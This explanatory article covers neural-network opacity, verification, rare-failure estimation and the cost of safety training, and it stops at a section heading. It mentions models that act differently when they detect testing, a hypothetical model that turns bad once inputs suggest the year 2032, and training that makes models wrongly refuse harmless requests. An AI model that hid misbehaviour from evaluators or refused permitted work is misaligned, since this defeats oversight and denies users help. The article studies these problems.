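# Why constraining a neural network can make it less useful, and what "black box" means for predicting its behaviour

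## What a trained network is and what people mean by a black box

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends far more on a large set of numbers, called weights, than on instructions written by a programmer. A training procedure sets the weights by trial and correction on examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on neural networks, as do programs that recognise faces or work out the shapes of proteins. Because training sets the weights, these systems do things that their developers neither wrote nor foresaw, and developers who try to remove an unwanted behaviour sometimes remove an ability with it. People often describe this difficulty by calling the network a black box, but the phrase has more than one meaning, and people can easily switch between them without noticing during an argument.

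### From text to weights to assistant

The unit of a network is the neuron, a small calculation loosely modelled on a brain cell. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function f:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, and b is another number learned during training. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the input of the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in a network that handles images, early layers may respond to edges and later ones to faces. The activations change with every input, but the weights stay fixed once training ends.

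In a language model, the input is a stretch of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for every token that could come next. Training begins with random weights. The program takes a passage of real text, looks up the probability p that the network gave to the token that actually follows, and scores the error as −log p. That is zero if the network gave the right token a probability of 1, and it grows as p shrinks. Calculus then supplies, for each weight, the slope of the error, meaning how much the error would rise if that weight rose a little. The program moves every weight a small step downhill:

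new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

The program repeats this for an enormous number of passages. To write text, the program draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the network again.

In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published microgpt, a program that trains and runs a small language model in about 200 lines of Python, short enough to read in one sitting. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) quotes his opening comment: "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency." According to *microgpt demystifying llms*, the model has 4,192 weights, while the models behind ChatGPT have hundreds of billions. Someone could know every line of the file and still not know what the trained model will write, because no line specifies its output.

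*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives training figures for a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger version, a full-sized model, has 32 billion weights. In its first stage of training, called pretraining, it learned to predict the next token on about 5.5 trillion tokens of text. Pretraining and the two shorter stages that followed took about 47 days on up to 1,024 chips. The resulting model predicts text but is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as an exam paper would.

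Post-training took about nine more days and turned the model into an assistant. The developers first trained the model to imitate worked examples, then to prefer the better of two answers, and finally used rewards to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 45 billion tokens of text across these stages, less than a hundredth of what pretraining used. Post-training adjusts the same weights as pretraining. It makes some outputs more likely and others less likely, but it doesn't add a rule that a developer could later look up and edit. Developers can also put filters and written instructions around a model. People can read these, but how the model responds to a written instruction still depends on the weights.

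### The van that steered by the grass

A self-driving vehicle from around 1990 shows the same thing on a scale one person can grasp. Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, built ALVINN, a network that took in a camera picture of 30 by 32 dots and gave out a steering direction. According to Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, a programmer would otherwise have to decide which features of the road matter, write detectors for them, and devise a rule for steering by their positions. Pomerleau did none of this; instead, a person drove for about five minutes while the training program adjusted the weights to match the driver's steering. An earlier version had needed half an hour of training to drive as well as systems that took other groups at the university many months to program by hand. Pomerleau wrote of that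 version, in the paper *ALVINN*, that "the data, not the programmer, determines the salient image features".

Training data could also lead the network to rely on the wrong parts of the picture. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) describes how, in 1991, the test vehicle, a Humvee, suddenly swerved as it approached a bridge, and Pomerleau grabbed the wheel. His doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), explains the cause. Training had covered about two miles of highway with a grass median on the left. The more grass in the upper left corner of the picture, the further left the vehicle was and the more it needed to turn right. Training therefore put large weights on that corner and small ones on most of the road. At the bridge, a concrete barrier replaced the grass, and the network could no longer steer correctly.

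Pomerleau could see this by drawing the weights as a picture, with positive weights pale and negative ones dark. The network had few enough weights to draw, 3,994 according to Interactive Systems Labs' *Lecture ALVINN*.

Fixing the fault was harder. Pomerleau tried adding random speckle to the pictures, a common way to stop a network from depending on quirks of its training examples. He tested several strengths, and every network trained this way steered worse than the original. The speckle had blurred the thin lane markings and left only the big patch of grass visible, so the network learned to rely on the grass even more. A more specific disturbance worked. Three out of four times a picture was shown to the network, the program added or recoloured one solid patch, usually near the upper corners, to imitate passing cars and guardrails. The network trained without these patches had driven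 about four miles before the bridge. The best run with them crossed the same bridge and covered 21.2 miles, ending when the road changed width.

The magazine told the story as an early struggle with the black-box problem. In his thesis, Pomerleau used it to support nearly the opposite point. One of his central claims there is that neural networks "are not just black boxes", because people can analyse what goes on inside them. The network had fewer than 4,000 weights, but Pomerleau admitted that reading them by eye gave only a rough explanation and that some large weights in the diagrams fitted no interpretation.

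### Secret, too complex, or unpredictable

Some programs are black boxes because their owners keep the workings secret. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), drawing on the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, gives the example of a program that courts use to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. Its owner treats the workings as property, but the documentation indicates that the calculation is simple enough for people to follow if it were published.

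Publication does much less to make a language model understandable, because it removes the secrecy but not the complexity. Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3's weights, training data, code, training logs and copies of the model saved during training, so anyone with the hardware can inspect every activation. But a complete trace of every neuron's firing would be "completely uninterpretable to a human", as the computer scientist Alan Fern put it in Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI* (2017). According to the philosopher Beisbart (2026), part of what is missing is an informative description at a level between billions of numbers and the bare statement that the model predicts the next word. This opacity affects engineers as well as users, so *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) separates it from the "shallow" kind that only users face.

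A third complaint is that nobody can tell in advance what the system will do. This is better called unpredictability, since it can arise even when every part of the system is visible and easy to follow. In a footnote to his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, mentions cellular automata as an example of systems that people understand in principle but not in detail. A simple cellular automaton is a row of cells that turn black or white according to a short fixed rule about their neighbours. Each step is easy to check, but for some rules nobody knows a much quicker way to find the thousandth row than to work through the rows before it. Training a network may involve a related difficulty. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes not understanding a trained network's outputs from not understanding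 how training produced that network, and argues that small differences at the start of training can grow into large ones by the end.

Conversely, a system can be too complex to follow and still be predictable in the respect that matters to its users. AlphaFold 2, a network from Google DeepMind, has predicted structures for over 200 million proteins, and most of those that researchers have checked against measurements have turned out to be very accurate. Beisbart (2026) argues in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that, given this record, it seems fair to expect the next prediction to be right or close to it. Biologists can foresee that the prediction will be good, but not which structure the network will predict.

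### Explaining, predicting and controlling

Explaining a behaviour means giving its cause, predicting it means saying beforehand that it will happen, and controlling it means bringing it about or preventing it. An explanation of a behaviour is not always enough to predict or control it. When Pomerleau's van swerved, the explanation was good but came only afterwards. It also did not lead to a fix, because the standard remedy for that kind of fault made the driving worse.

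Doctors can often predict what a drug will do without being able to explain how it works. "A huge number of drugs we give are black boxes," the biomedical researcher Joel Dudley told Scientific American; doctors give them because clinical trials have shown their effects. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, recalls that physicists used some Monte Carlo simulations, which compute an answer from many random samples, even though they were inscrutable in practice. People can also predict things they can't control, as astronomers do when they forecast an eclipse to the second.

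A network can be controlled without either. For highway driving, Pomerleau limited the sharpest turn the network could command to a radius of 100 metres, compared with 20 metres elsewhere. The limit held regardless of what the network computed or why. The van could no longer take tight corners, but highways have none, and the narrower range gave finer steering. So this constraint made the vehicle safer and, for that job, better. Much of the dispute about constraining language models is over whether it can be done with as little loss of ability.

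### The claims, and what "useful" means

Three claims run through the debate. The first is that even the people who make these networks don't understand them. Amodei writes that people outside the field are often surprised to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and he calls this essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. The computer scientist Jeff Clune had made the same complaint about neural networks to Scientific American in 2016, saying that researchers were "no closer to understanding them than we are a human brain".

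Amodei's claim is fairly narrow. Developers choose the architecture, the kind of data and the training algorithm, but they can't explain precisely why a model picks one word over another. Whether this is "unprecedented" is also open to question, given Dudley's drugs. Amodei's more important step is the later argument that because developers don't understand the internal mechanisms, they "cannot meaningfully predict" harmful behaviour. AlphaFold 2 suggests that this doesn't follow in general. Amodei does have an answer for deception, the case that matters most. If a model tends to mislead, its good behaviour under observation is weak evidence, because a track record is only useful if the system behaves the same way when nobody is checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* strengthens that answer with the finding that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use.

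The second claim, that constraining a network makes it less useful, does not come from any one person. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told Scientific American that getting a very complex system one doesn't fully understand "to behave itself is a profound problem". He was describing how hard the task is, while the stronger claim is that a model loses some ability when its developers train it to behave well. That loss is called the alignment tax.

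The third claim is that research on the inside of networks can close the gap. Amodei hopes for a "true 'MRI for AI'", a scan that would diagnose faults even in very advanced models, and in 2025 he bet strongly that it would exist within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei has a stake in this research, and he says openly in his essay that Anthropic means to seek a commercial advantage from it.

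The second claim can't be tested until "useful" is defined, and the word has at least four meanings. One is ability, such as how many mathematics problems a model solves or whether its code runs. Another is willingness, because a model that could answer a harmless question but declines doesn't help the person asking. The third is cost and speed. Ettinger and colleagues released one version of Olmo 3 that writes out its reasoning before it answers and another that skips this step to reply sooner, and which is more useful depends on the job. The fourth is what customers will pay for, which can conflict with the other three. Amodei points out that banks and operators of safety-critical systems leave AI out of many applications because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour, and that the law requires explanations for some decisions, such as mortgage decisions. Such buyers might pay more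 for a more constrained model, even if it scored lower on every test.

The evidence comes in very different kinds. A mathematical proof covers every network that meets its assumptions, but the models people use may not meet them. Controlled experiments can show that a particular constraint caused a particular loss, though usually in smaller models than those on sale. Products in use show what happens at full scale, but the company has often changed several things at once. In prediction tests, people or programs say beforehand what a model will do, and researchers count how often they are right. This measures foresight without requiring any explanation. Surveys record only what experts believe. Studies of weights and activations look for the explanation directly, but it is hard to tell a true account from a merely plausible one. Investigations of real incidents come closest to what people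 worry about, but they begin after the event and depend on whatever the developer recorded.

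## What mathematics says about predicting and constraining a network

A developer who wants to be certain how a network will behave can try to prove it. Running the network shows what it does with one input, but a proof has to cover a whole range of inputs, usually infinitely many, so the developer can't test them one by one.

### Proving that something never happens

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed how hard such proofs can be. They studied networks in which each neuron's calculation ends with a fixed function called the ReLU, a very common choice that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero (ReLU(z) = max(0, z)). The user describes a range of inputs and a range of bad outputs using linear inequalities, then asks whether any input in the first range leads to an output in the second. If none does, the network is safe in that respect for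 every input in the range.

This question is NP-complete. If someone produces a bad input, a single run of the network confirms it. But finding one, or showing that none exists, is in general as hard as 3-SAT, a logic puzzle made of clauses such as "x or y or not z". The task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. Katz and colleagues proved the link by turning any such puzzle into a network. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and each clause needs a single ReLU:

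clause = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

The result is 0 if all three parts are 0, and 1 otherwise. The network then adds up the results for its n clauses, and the total reaches n only if every clause is true. A method that could always determine quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

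A ReLU network is hard to check because each ReLU has a bend, where it switches between off and on. Once you fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, the whole network is linear and easy to check. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, a number with 91 digits.

NP-completeness describes the worst case. Some networks will defeat every known method, but a particular trained network may not be one of them. Katz and colleagues tested their program on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs and took in the positions and speeds of two aircraft. Together the networks took up less than three megabytes and replaced a lookup table of over two gigabytes. The program often had to guess the state of only about a tenth of the ReLUs before the remaining limits settled the others. It proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear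 of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Another property took about four and a half days of computing to prove for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. The program also found a fault, an input for which a network's advice disagreed with the table.

The tools are much better now. Researchers compare them at a yearly contest, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The largest network in the contest, an image classifier, has 138 million weights. Two people at Stony Brook University built the runner-up tool, vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

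Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, are much harder to verify. The contest's transformer benchmark contains two networks, each with between 68,000 and 76,000 weights, and the team that supplied them deliberately made them shallow and narrow. The tool only has to show that the label on a small picture stays the same if every colour value shifts by at most one part in 255. The contest's sentence classifier has about 4,000 weights and isn't a transformer. Olmo 3, the 32-billion-weight language model described earlier, is more than 200 times the size of the largest network in the contest and about 400,000 times the size of those two transformers. A network's inclusion in the contest also doesn't mean that even one tool can finish the task on it.

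### Finding the part responsible

Researchers could look for the part of a network that produces a behaviour, instead of proving something about the whole network. Such a part, called a circuit, is a subset of the neurons and the connections between them. If a small circuit accounted for the behaviour, researchers could study that circuit and ignore the rest of the network.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how hard different versions of this search are. They analysed plain layered networks, which also make up a large part of every transformer. Finding a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the full network on one particular input is NP-complete. Finding one that matches on all inputs is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a mismatch on every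 possible input. The search remains hard in shallow networks. Accepting a circuit that is only close to the smallest doesn't help either, since all five kinds of approximation they considered are intractable in the worst case.

Some related problems are easy, however. A program can quickly find neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another. It can also quickly find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the network's output on a given input and contains at least one neuron whose removal would change that output. It can do this by switching off neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons that were still on just before the change form the circuit, and the last one switched off is necessary. The circuit may still contain any number of unnecessary neurons.

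Adolfi and colleagues think this explains some puzzling results from practice. One automated method removes a component whenever doing so barely affects the output. Because the method is fast, it is unlikely to find the smallest circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. Users may take such a circuit for the full explanation and find that it stops matching the network on new inputs. Adolfi and colleagues allow that trained networks might have some structure that makes the hard searches feasible, but they judge that the experimental evidence so far suggests they don't.

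### Whether a system must be run to be predicted

In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, the policy writer Dean Ball compares neural networks to markets and evolution, which produce order without a designer, and suggests that networks are computationally irreducible. Stephen Wolfram coined the term for processes whose results can only be found by running every step, like some of the cellular automata mentioned earlier. If networks are irreducible, someone could trace every step of one and still have no explanation shorter than the trace.

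Even if neural networks are irreducible in this sense, a developer can still find out what a network does with a given input by running it before release, which takes little computation compared with training. Irreducibility would make it hard to predict what the network does with inputs that nobody has tried.

A general tendency is often what matters for those, and it can be predictable even when exact outputs aren't, as with AlphaFold 2. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 ones and zeros. Nobody knows a way to get the string for a particular input without doing the computation, but by treating the output as random, anyone can predict that about one string in 1,024 will start with ten zeros. The aircraft proofs are another counterexample, since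 they covered infinitely many encounters without running the network on each.

Ball concedes much of this, and expects diligent engineering to make networks "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable", though perhaps never perfectly so. But he writes that, if Wolfram is right, there would seem to be a trade-off between how understandable a network is and how powerful it is, because forcing a network to be understandable would prevent it from using irreducible processes. This is a conjecture, and Wolfram says only that a network restricted in this way would be unlikely to be as successful.

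The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a mostly theoretical research group, is betting against irreducibility. Its executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* that when a computation has surprised people, they have eventually explained it in essentially every case. Examples include billiard balls that gather on one side of a simulated table and the frequency of prime numbers. This track record is hard to judge, since mathematicians choose which surprises to work on. The director also admits that nobody can yet analyse the workings of GPT-5.6, a recent OpenAI model, to predict how often it will solve simple mathematics problems, so the only way to find out is to run it. The director considers it very likely that such explanations exist, but puts the chance that people can find them with reasonable resources below one half. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious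 goals before AI makes its work obsolete.

### What clean tests can establish

Without a proof, developers rely on testing, and simple arithmetic limits what that can tell them. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of requests. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a single failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

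(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion similar requests would produce about 300,000 failures. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't establish that. The developer would need about three billion tests without a failure to lower the bound to one expected failure in a billion requests.

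The same calculation applies to the aircraft system. Katz and colleagues report that earlier certification methods included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even with no failures in any of them, the upper bound on the failure rate would be two per million encounters of the same kind.

The weak point is the phrase "of the same kind", because the calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the requests the model will get. Users who try to provoke a failure break that assumption, and so does a model that behaves differently when its input looks like a test. In either case, a failure with a one-in-a-billion rate in testing could be common in use.

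### Estimating failures too rare to see

ARC's approach is to estimate the probability of a rare failure without waiting for it to happen. Wu and Hilton tried this on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or "She screamed:" followed by scraps of text in capitals. In place of a disaster, they used a harmless rare event, in which the model's top choice for the next token was one they had picked arbitrarily. They ran each model about four billion times on each kind of input to get the true probabilities, and kept tokens that were the top choice between once in 100,000 and once in a billion times. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce the event in most cases.

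Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of an input and q(x) the new one, then

probability of the event = average over inputs from q of [p(x)/q(x) if the event happens, 0 if not]

An input sampled 1,000 times as often as it should be is given a weight of one thousandth. To choose the sampling distribution q, Wu and Hilton used gradients, the same slopes that guide training, to find which input tokens made the target more likely.

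A third method was designed to work without examples of the event. It recorded the activations at the model's last layer for a sample of inputs and split each set of activations into two parts. It then treated the parts as independent and combined every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 samples into about four billion artificial cases, and a sorting trick avoids going through them individually. The estimate will be off if the two parts are linked in the real model.

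Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better than the method based on splitting activations. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the outputs, hardly improved on guessing the same number every time. The scoring rule penalised underestimates much more than overestimates, with a penalty of 6.7 points for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. This asymmetry makes sense if the event is a dangerous failure.

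ARC still prefers methods that look inside the model. In the talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), Hilton gave the example of a model that behaves well until its inputs indicate that the year is 2032. Importance sampling needs an input that triggers the bad behaviour, so someone would have to write convincing news from 2032. Examining the internals might instead reveal three neurons that each respond to a different sign of the date, and show that the model behaves badly when all three fire. If each fired on one document in a thousand, independently of the others, the estimated probability of bad behaviour would be one in a billion, even though nobody had seen all three fire together.

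This has not yet worked on a realistic model. Wu and Hilton studied the output of a single token, which a filter could easily block, whereas the failures that worry people usually unfold over many steps. By October 2025 the group had gone back to simpler networks with random weights, which have no learned structure to find. It had a method for those networks that looked likely to beat sampling, but Hilton said they had not shown this for realistic transformers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities in the same range by splitting the rare event into a series of less rare steps. If four steps each have a 1% chance, given the one before, the whole event has a chance of one in 100 million, and a program can estimate the chance of each step from a few thousand samples. Other researchers forecast rare behaviour from ordinary samples of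 a model's outputs.

### The penalty for drifting

Mathematics can also describe what happens when developers try to change a model's behaviour. Developers who train a model by reward often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the reward measures what they want imperfectly and the starting model has abilities they want to keep.

Write π₀(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y to request x, π(y|x) for the same probability after training, and r(x,y) for the reward. Training then tries to maximise

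average reward − β × average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

Both averages are over the new model's answers. The second one, known as the KL divergence, measures drift, and β sets how heavily drift counts. The best possible result is

π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π\* into the objective turns it into a constant minus β times the drift of π from π\*. Drift is never negative, so the objective is largest when π equals π\*. Wu and Hilton give the same formula in a footnote to describe how they reweighted their inputs.

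The trained model gives each answer its probability under the starting model, multiplied by a factor that depends on the answer's reward. When β is large, the factors are all close to 1, so the probabilities change little. As β shrinks, nearly all the probability moves to the answers with the highest reward.

Suppose a model answers 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time, both for a harmful request and for a harmless one that resembles it. Suppose also that the reward can't tell the two apart, and scores a refusal two points above an answer in both cases. The formula then gives these results:

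| | β = 2 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request: the model still answers | 77% | 14% |
| Harmless request: the model wrongly refuses | 23% | 86% |

No setting of β makes both rows low, because the reward treats the two requests identically and the rows therefore always add up to 100%. A reward that distinguished the two requests could lower both numbers at once. In this example, the loss of usefulness comes from the error in the reward rather than from constraint itself.

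The exponential in the formula is never zero, so training makes an unwanted answer rarer without removing it altogether, and rare failures remain a problem. The formula also limits how easily new answers can become common. If the starting model gives an answer once in a million tries, that answer's reward must be about 14β higher than the others' for it to become as likely as all of them together. A heavy drift penalty, meaning a large β, therefore holds back good new behaviour as well as bad.

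The formula can't explain why training a model to refuse dangerous requests would make it worse at mathematics. The formula treats every request separately, as if a developer could change the answers to one without affecting the rest. In a real network the same weights produce all the answers, so changing them for one request can affect others.

### The angle between safety and ability

This side effect is easiest to see in two dimensions. Training is then a small step on a map, where one arrow shows the direction in which safety improves fastest and another does the same for some ability. Suppose the safety arrow is (1, 0) and the ability arrow is (−0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. For a small step, we get the change in each quantity by multiplying the step's components by the matching components of that quantity's arrow and adding the products.

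A step of length 0.1 straight along the safety arrow is (0.1, 0). Safety rises by 0.1, and ability changes by 0.1 × (−0.6) = −0.06. To avoid that loss, the developer can remove the part of the step that works against ability, a move known as projection:

(1, 0) + 0.6 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, 0.48)

The new step, scaled by 0.1, is (0.064, 0.048). The change in ability is −0.6 × 0.064 + 0.8 × 0.048 = 0, so ability stays level, but safety rises by only 0.064 instead of 0.1. Part of this shortfall arises because the step is now only 0.08 long. Stretching it back to 0.1 gives (0.08, 0.06), which raises safety by 0.08. Keeping ability level therefore reduces the safety gain by a fifth for a step of the same length.

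"Level" holds only to first order, meaning for steps so small that the curves of safety and ability look straight. If the ability curve bends downwards, ability still falls slightly, by an amount that grows with the square of the step's length, so a step ten times as long causes a hundred times the drop.

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, builds a general definition on this picture. The arrows now lie in the space of activations at one layer of the network, which has thousands of dimensions, and there is an arrow for each ability. Young defines the tax rate τ as the squared length of the part of the safety arrow that lies within the space spanned by the ability arrows. In the example it is 0.6² = 0.36. If B is the longest step allowed, the largest safety gain that leaves every ability level is

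B × √(1 − τ)

which gives 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, as before. Young connects B to the drift penalty, since a heavier penalty allows only a shorter step.

The tax rate is a flawed measure of harm because squaring removes the sign, so τ is the same whether safety training damages an ability or improves it. If the ability arrow were (0.6, 0.8), τ would still be 0.36, but the plain step would raise ability by 0.06. Safety and ability conflict when the two arrows point in opposite directions. When the arrows nearly coincide, safety and ability rise together by Young's own equation for the trade-off, although Young describes this as the hard case, in which any safety gain reduces ability by almost as much.

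The theory is more informative about the effect of network size. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to a right angle. If the directions are random, each unrelated ability adds on average 1/d to the tax rate τ, where d is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and 100 unrelated abilities, τ is about 0.024, and protecting all of them reduces the safety gain by little more than 1%. Larger networks should lose even less of the gain, unless the number of abilities to protect grows as fast as the network.

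The rest of the tax would come from abilities that really overlap with the unwanted behaviour, and a larger network wouldn't remove that part. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may draw on the same skills as manipulation, such as working out what the reader believes. This is a plausible illustration, but Young measured no models and acknowledges that the earlier experiments that fit the theory would also fit many other theories.

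Young also argues that protecting an ability can make it easier to reach two safety goals at once, if the goals pull that ability in opposite directions. In this model, however, a constraint can leave the achievable gain unchanged but can't increase it, because every step that leaves the ability alone was already available without the constraint. Suppose two goals are at right angles, one with an overlap of 0.5 with the ability and the other with −0.5. Holding the ability fixed shrinks the angle between the goals from 90 to about 71 degrees, but it also shortens the usable parts of the two arrows, and the largest equal gain on both goals stays at 0.71B.

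All of this assumes that safety and ability each correspond to a straight direction in the activations and that training moves the model only a little. It also describes average behaviour, and Young expects the tax to be higher for a model that must withstand deliberate attacks. Null-space training applies the projection to real models, where its effect on ability can be measured.

### Between the proof and the real system

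A correct proof may not hold for a network as it actually runs, because most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers and may round differently depending on the order in which they add. An output very close to a limit can therefore fall on one side in the proof and on the other in practice. Ladner and colleagues had to write special rules for such cases. If a tool's supposed counterexample missed the required output by no more than 0.0001, the tool received no penalty for a wrong answer, but the counterexample didn't count as evidence against a tool that had declared the network safe. The program that Katz and colleagues used for the aircraft networks also rounded numbers to save time, and they said that its results were therefore not strictly guaranteed.

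With a language model, the harder problem is to state precisely what the proof should establish. "Never report clear of conflict when another aircraft is directly ahead" can be written as inequalities about distances and angles, but "Never help anyone build a weapon" can't. For buggy code, Wu and Hilton suggest asking another model, GPT-4, whether the code contains bugs. This makes the property precise, but a proof would only establish what GPT-4 would output about the code. The geometric theory has the same gap because it takes the safety direction as given, and Young calls choosing that direction the harder problem.

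The aircraft networks show that this can go wrong even for a simple system. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The program found violations in 35 of the 36 networks it checked. The networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, and Katz and colleagues investigated and reported that the behaviour was acceptable. The property was stricter than necessary, although the proof method had worked.

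## Experiments that measure what safety training costs

To find out what safety training costs, researchers test a model's ability and safety, train it for safety, and run the same tests again. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the scores c₁ to c_K from K ability tests and takes the difference:

C = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K) / K

tax = C before training − C after training

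A negative tax means that the model got better, but *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts any improvement as a tax of zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which assumes what the experiments are meant to test. Another survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together, but not assuming that usefulness must fall.

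Results are easier to compare on a plot where each model is a point, with safety on the horizontal axis and ability on the vertical axis. Safety training that reduces ability moves the point right and down. Researchers should compare two training methods at a similar level of safety, because a method that barely changes a model will do little damage to it.

An average score can hide large differences between tasks. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes a model that was tested on three tasks after preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The model could still extract information from text, but it lost 3.5 points at writing a structured data format, and its performance collapsed on a routing task, which came out worst in all eight repeats. The number of relevant training examples didn't predict this pattern. The training data contained no examples of the extraction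 task, which the model could still do, and 171 relevant to the data format, at which it got slightly worse.

### The first measurements

OpenAI encountered this "alignment tax" in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. When it trained GPT-3 with rewards for answers that people preferred, the model got worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI reversed much of the decline by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reward training, so that each update also trained the model to predict that text.

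In the same year, Anthropic trained models of many sizes to be helpful and harmless. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an online essay, quotes the company's finding that the training "actually enhance[d] the capabilities of large models", while models with fewer than about 10 billion weights lost some capability.

Lin and colleagues compared several remedies in 2024. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, they found that training on human preferences reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and that averaging two models worked best against it. This needs no further training. Each weight is simply a mixture of its values before and after alignment:

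merged weight = α × (weight after) + (1 − α) × (weight before)

Moving α from 0 to 1 traces a path on the plot from the original model to the aligned one. Averaging helps if the path bulges outwards, so that a model halfway along keeps more than half of each model's advantage. Averaging still left a small loss of ability.

### A thousand refusals

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the design to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Their main model was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training Qwen-32B-instruct, an ordinary chat model with 32 billion weights, on worked examples of reasoning. They tested ability with AIME24 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). To measure safety, they sent the model 1,000 harmful requests from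 the BeaverTails dataset and had a classifier count the harmful answers.

They then trained each copy of the model on one of two sets of 1,000 examples, for five passes. In the DirectRefusal set, every harmful question came with the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. The SafeChain set had long and varied chains of thought from another reasoning model. All the figures below are percentages.

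| | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average ability | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight chips and removed nearly all the harmful answers. It also left the model worse on all three tests than it had been before anyone trained it to reason. SafeChain cost much less ability and removed about half of the harmful answers. (On AIME24, its ten-point drop is only three problems.)

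Huang and colleagues conclude that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off", at least when safety training follows reasoning training. The results for their two other models make this seem less certain. Training on SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's GPQA score by only one point, or two questions out of 198, although it also removed fewer harmful answers. A third model, LIMO32B, lost eight points on GPQA without the gain in safety that a trade-off implies. Its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

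The experiment also lacks an important control. DirectRefusal trains a model to refuse, but also to stop thinking after one line, which would badly hurt its performance on competition mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues didn't train a copy on 1,000 equally short answers to harmless questions, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from learning to refuse rather than from learning to think briefly. They also used only supervised fine-tuning, meaning imitation of worked examples, and they say the result may not hold for training by reward.

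### Keeping the update away from other abilities

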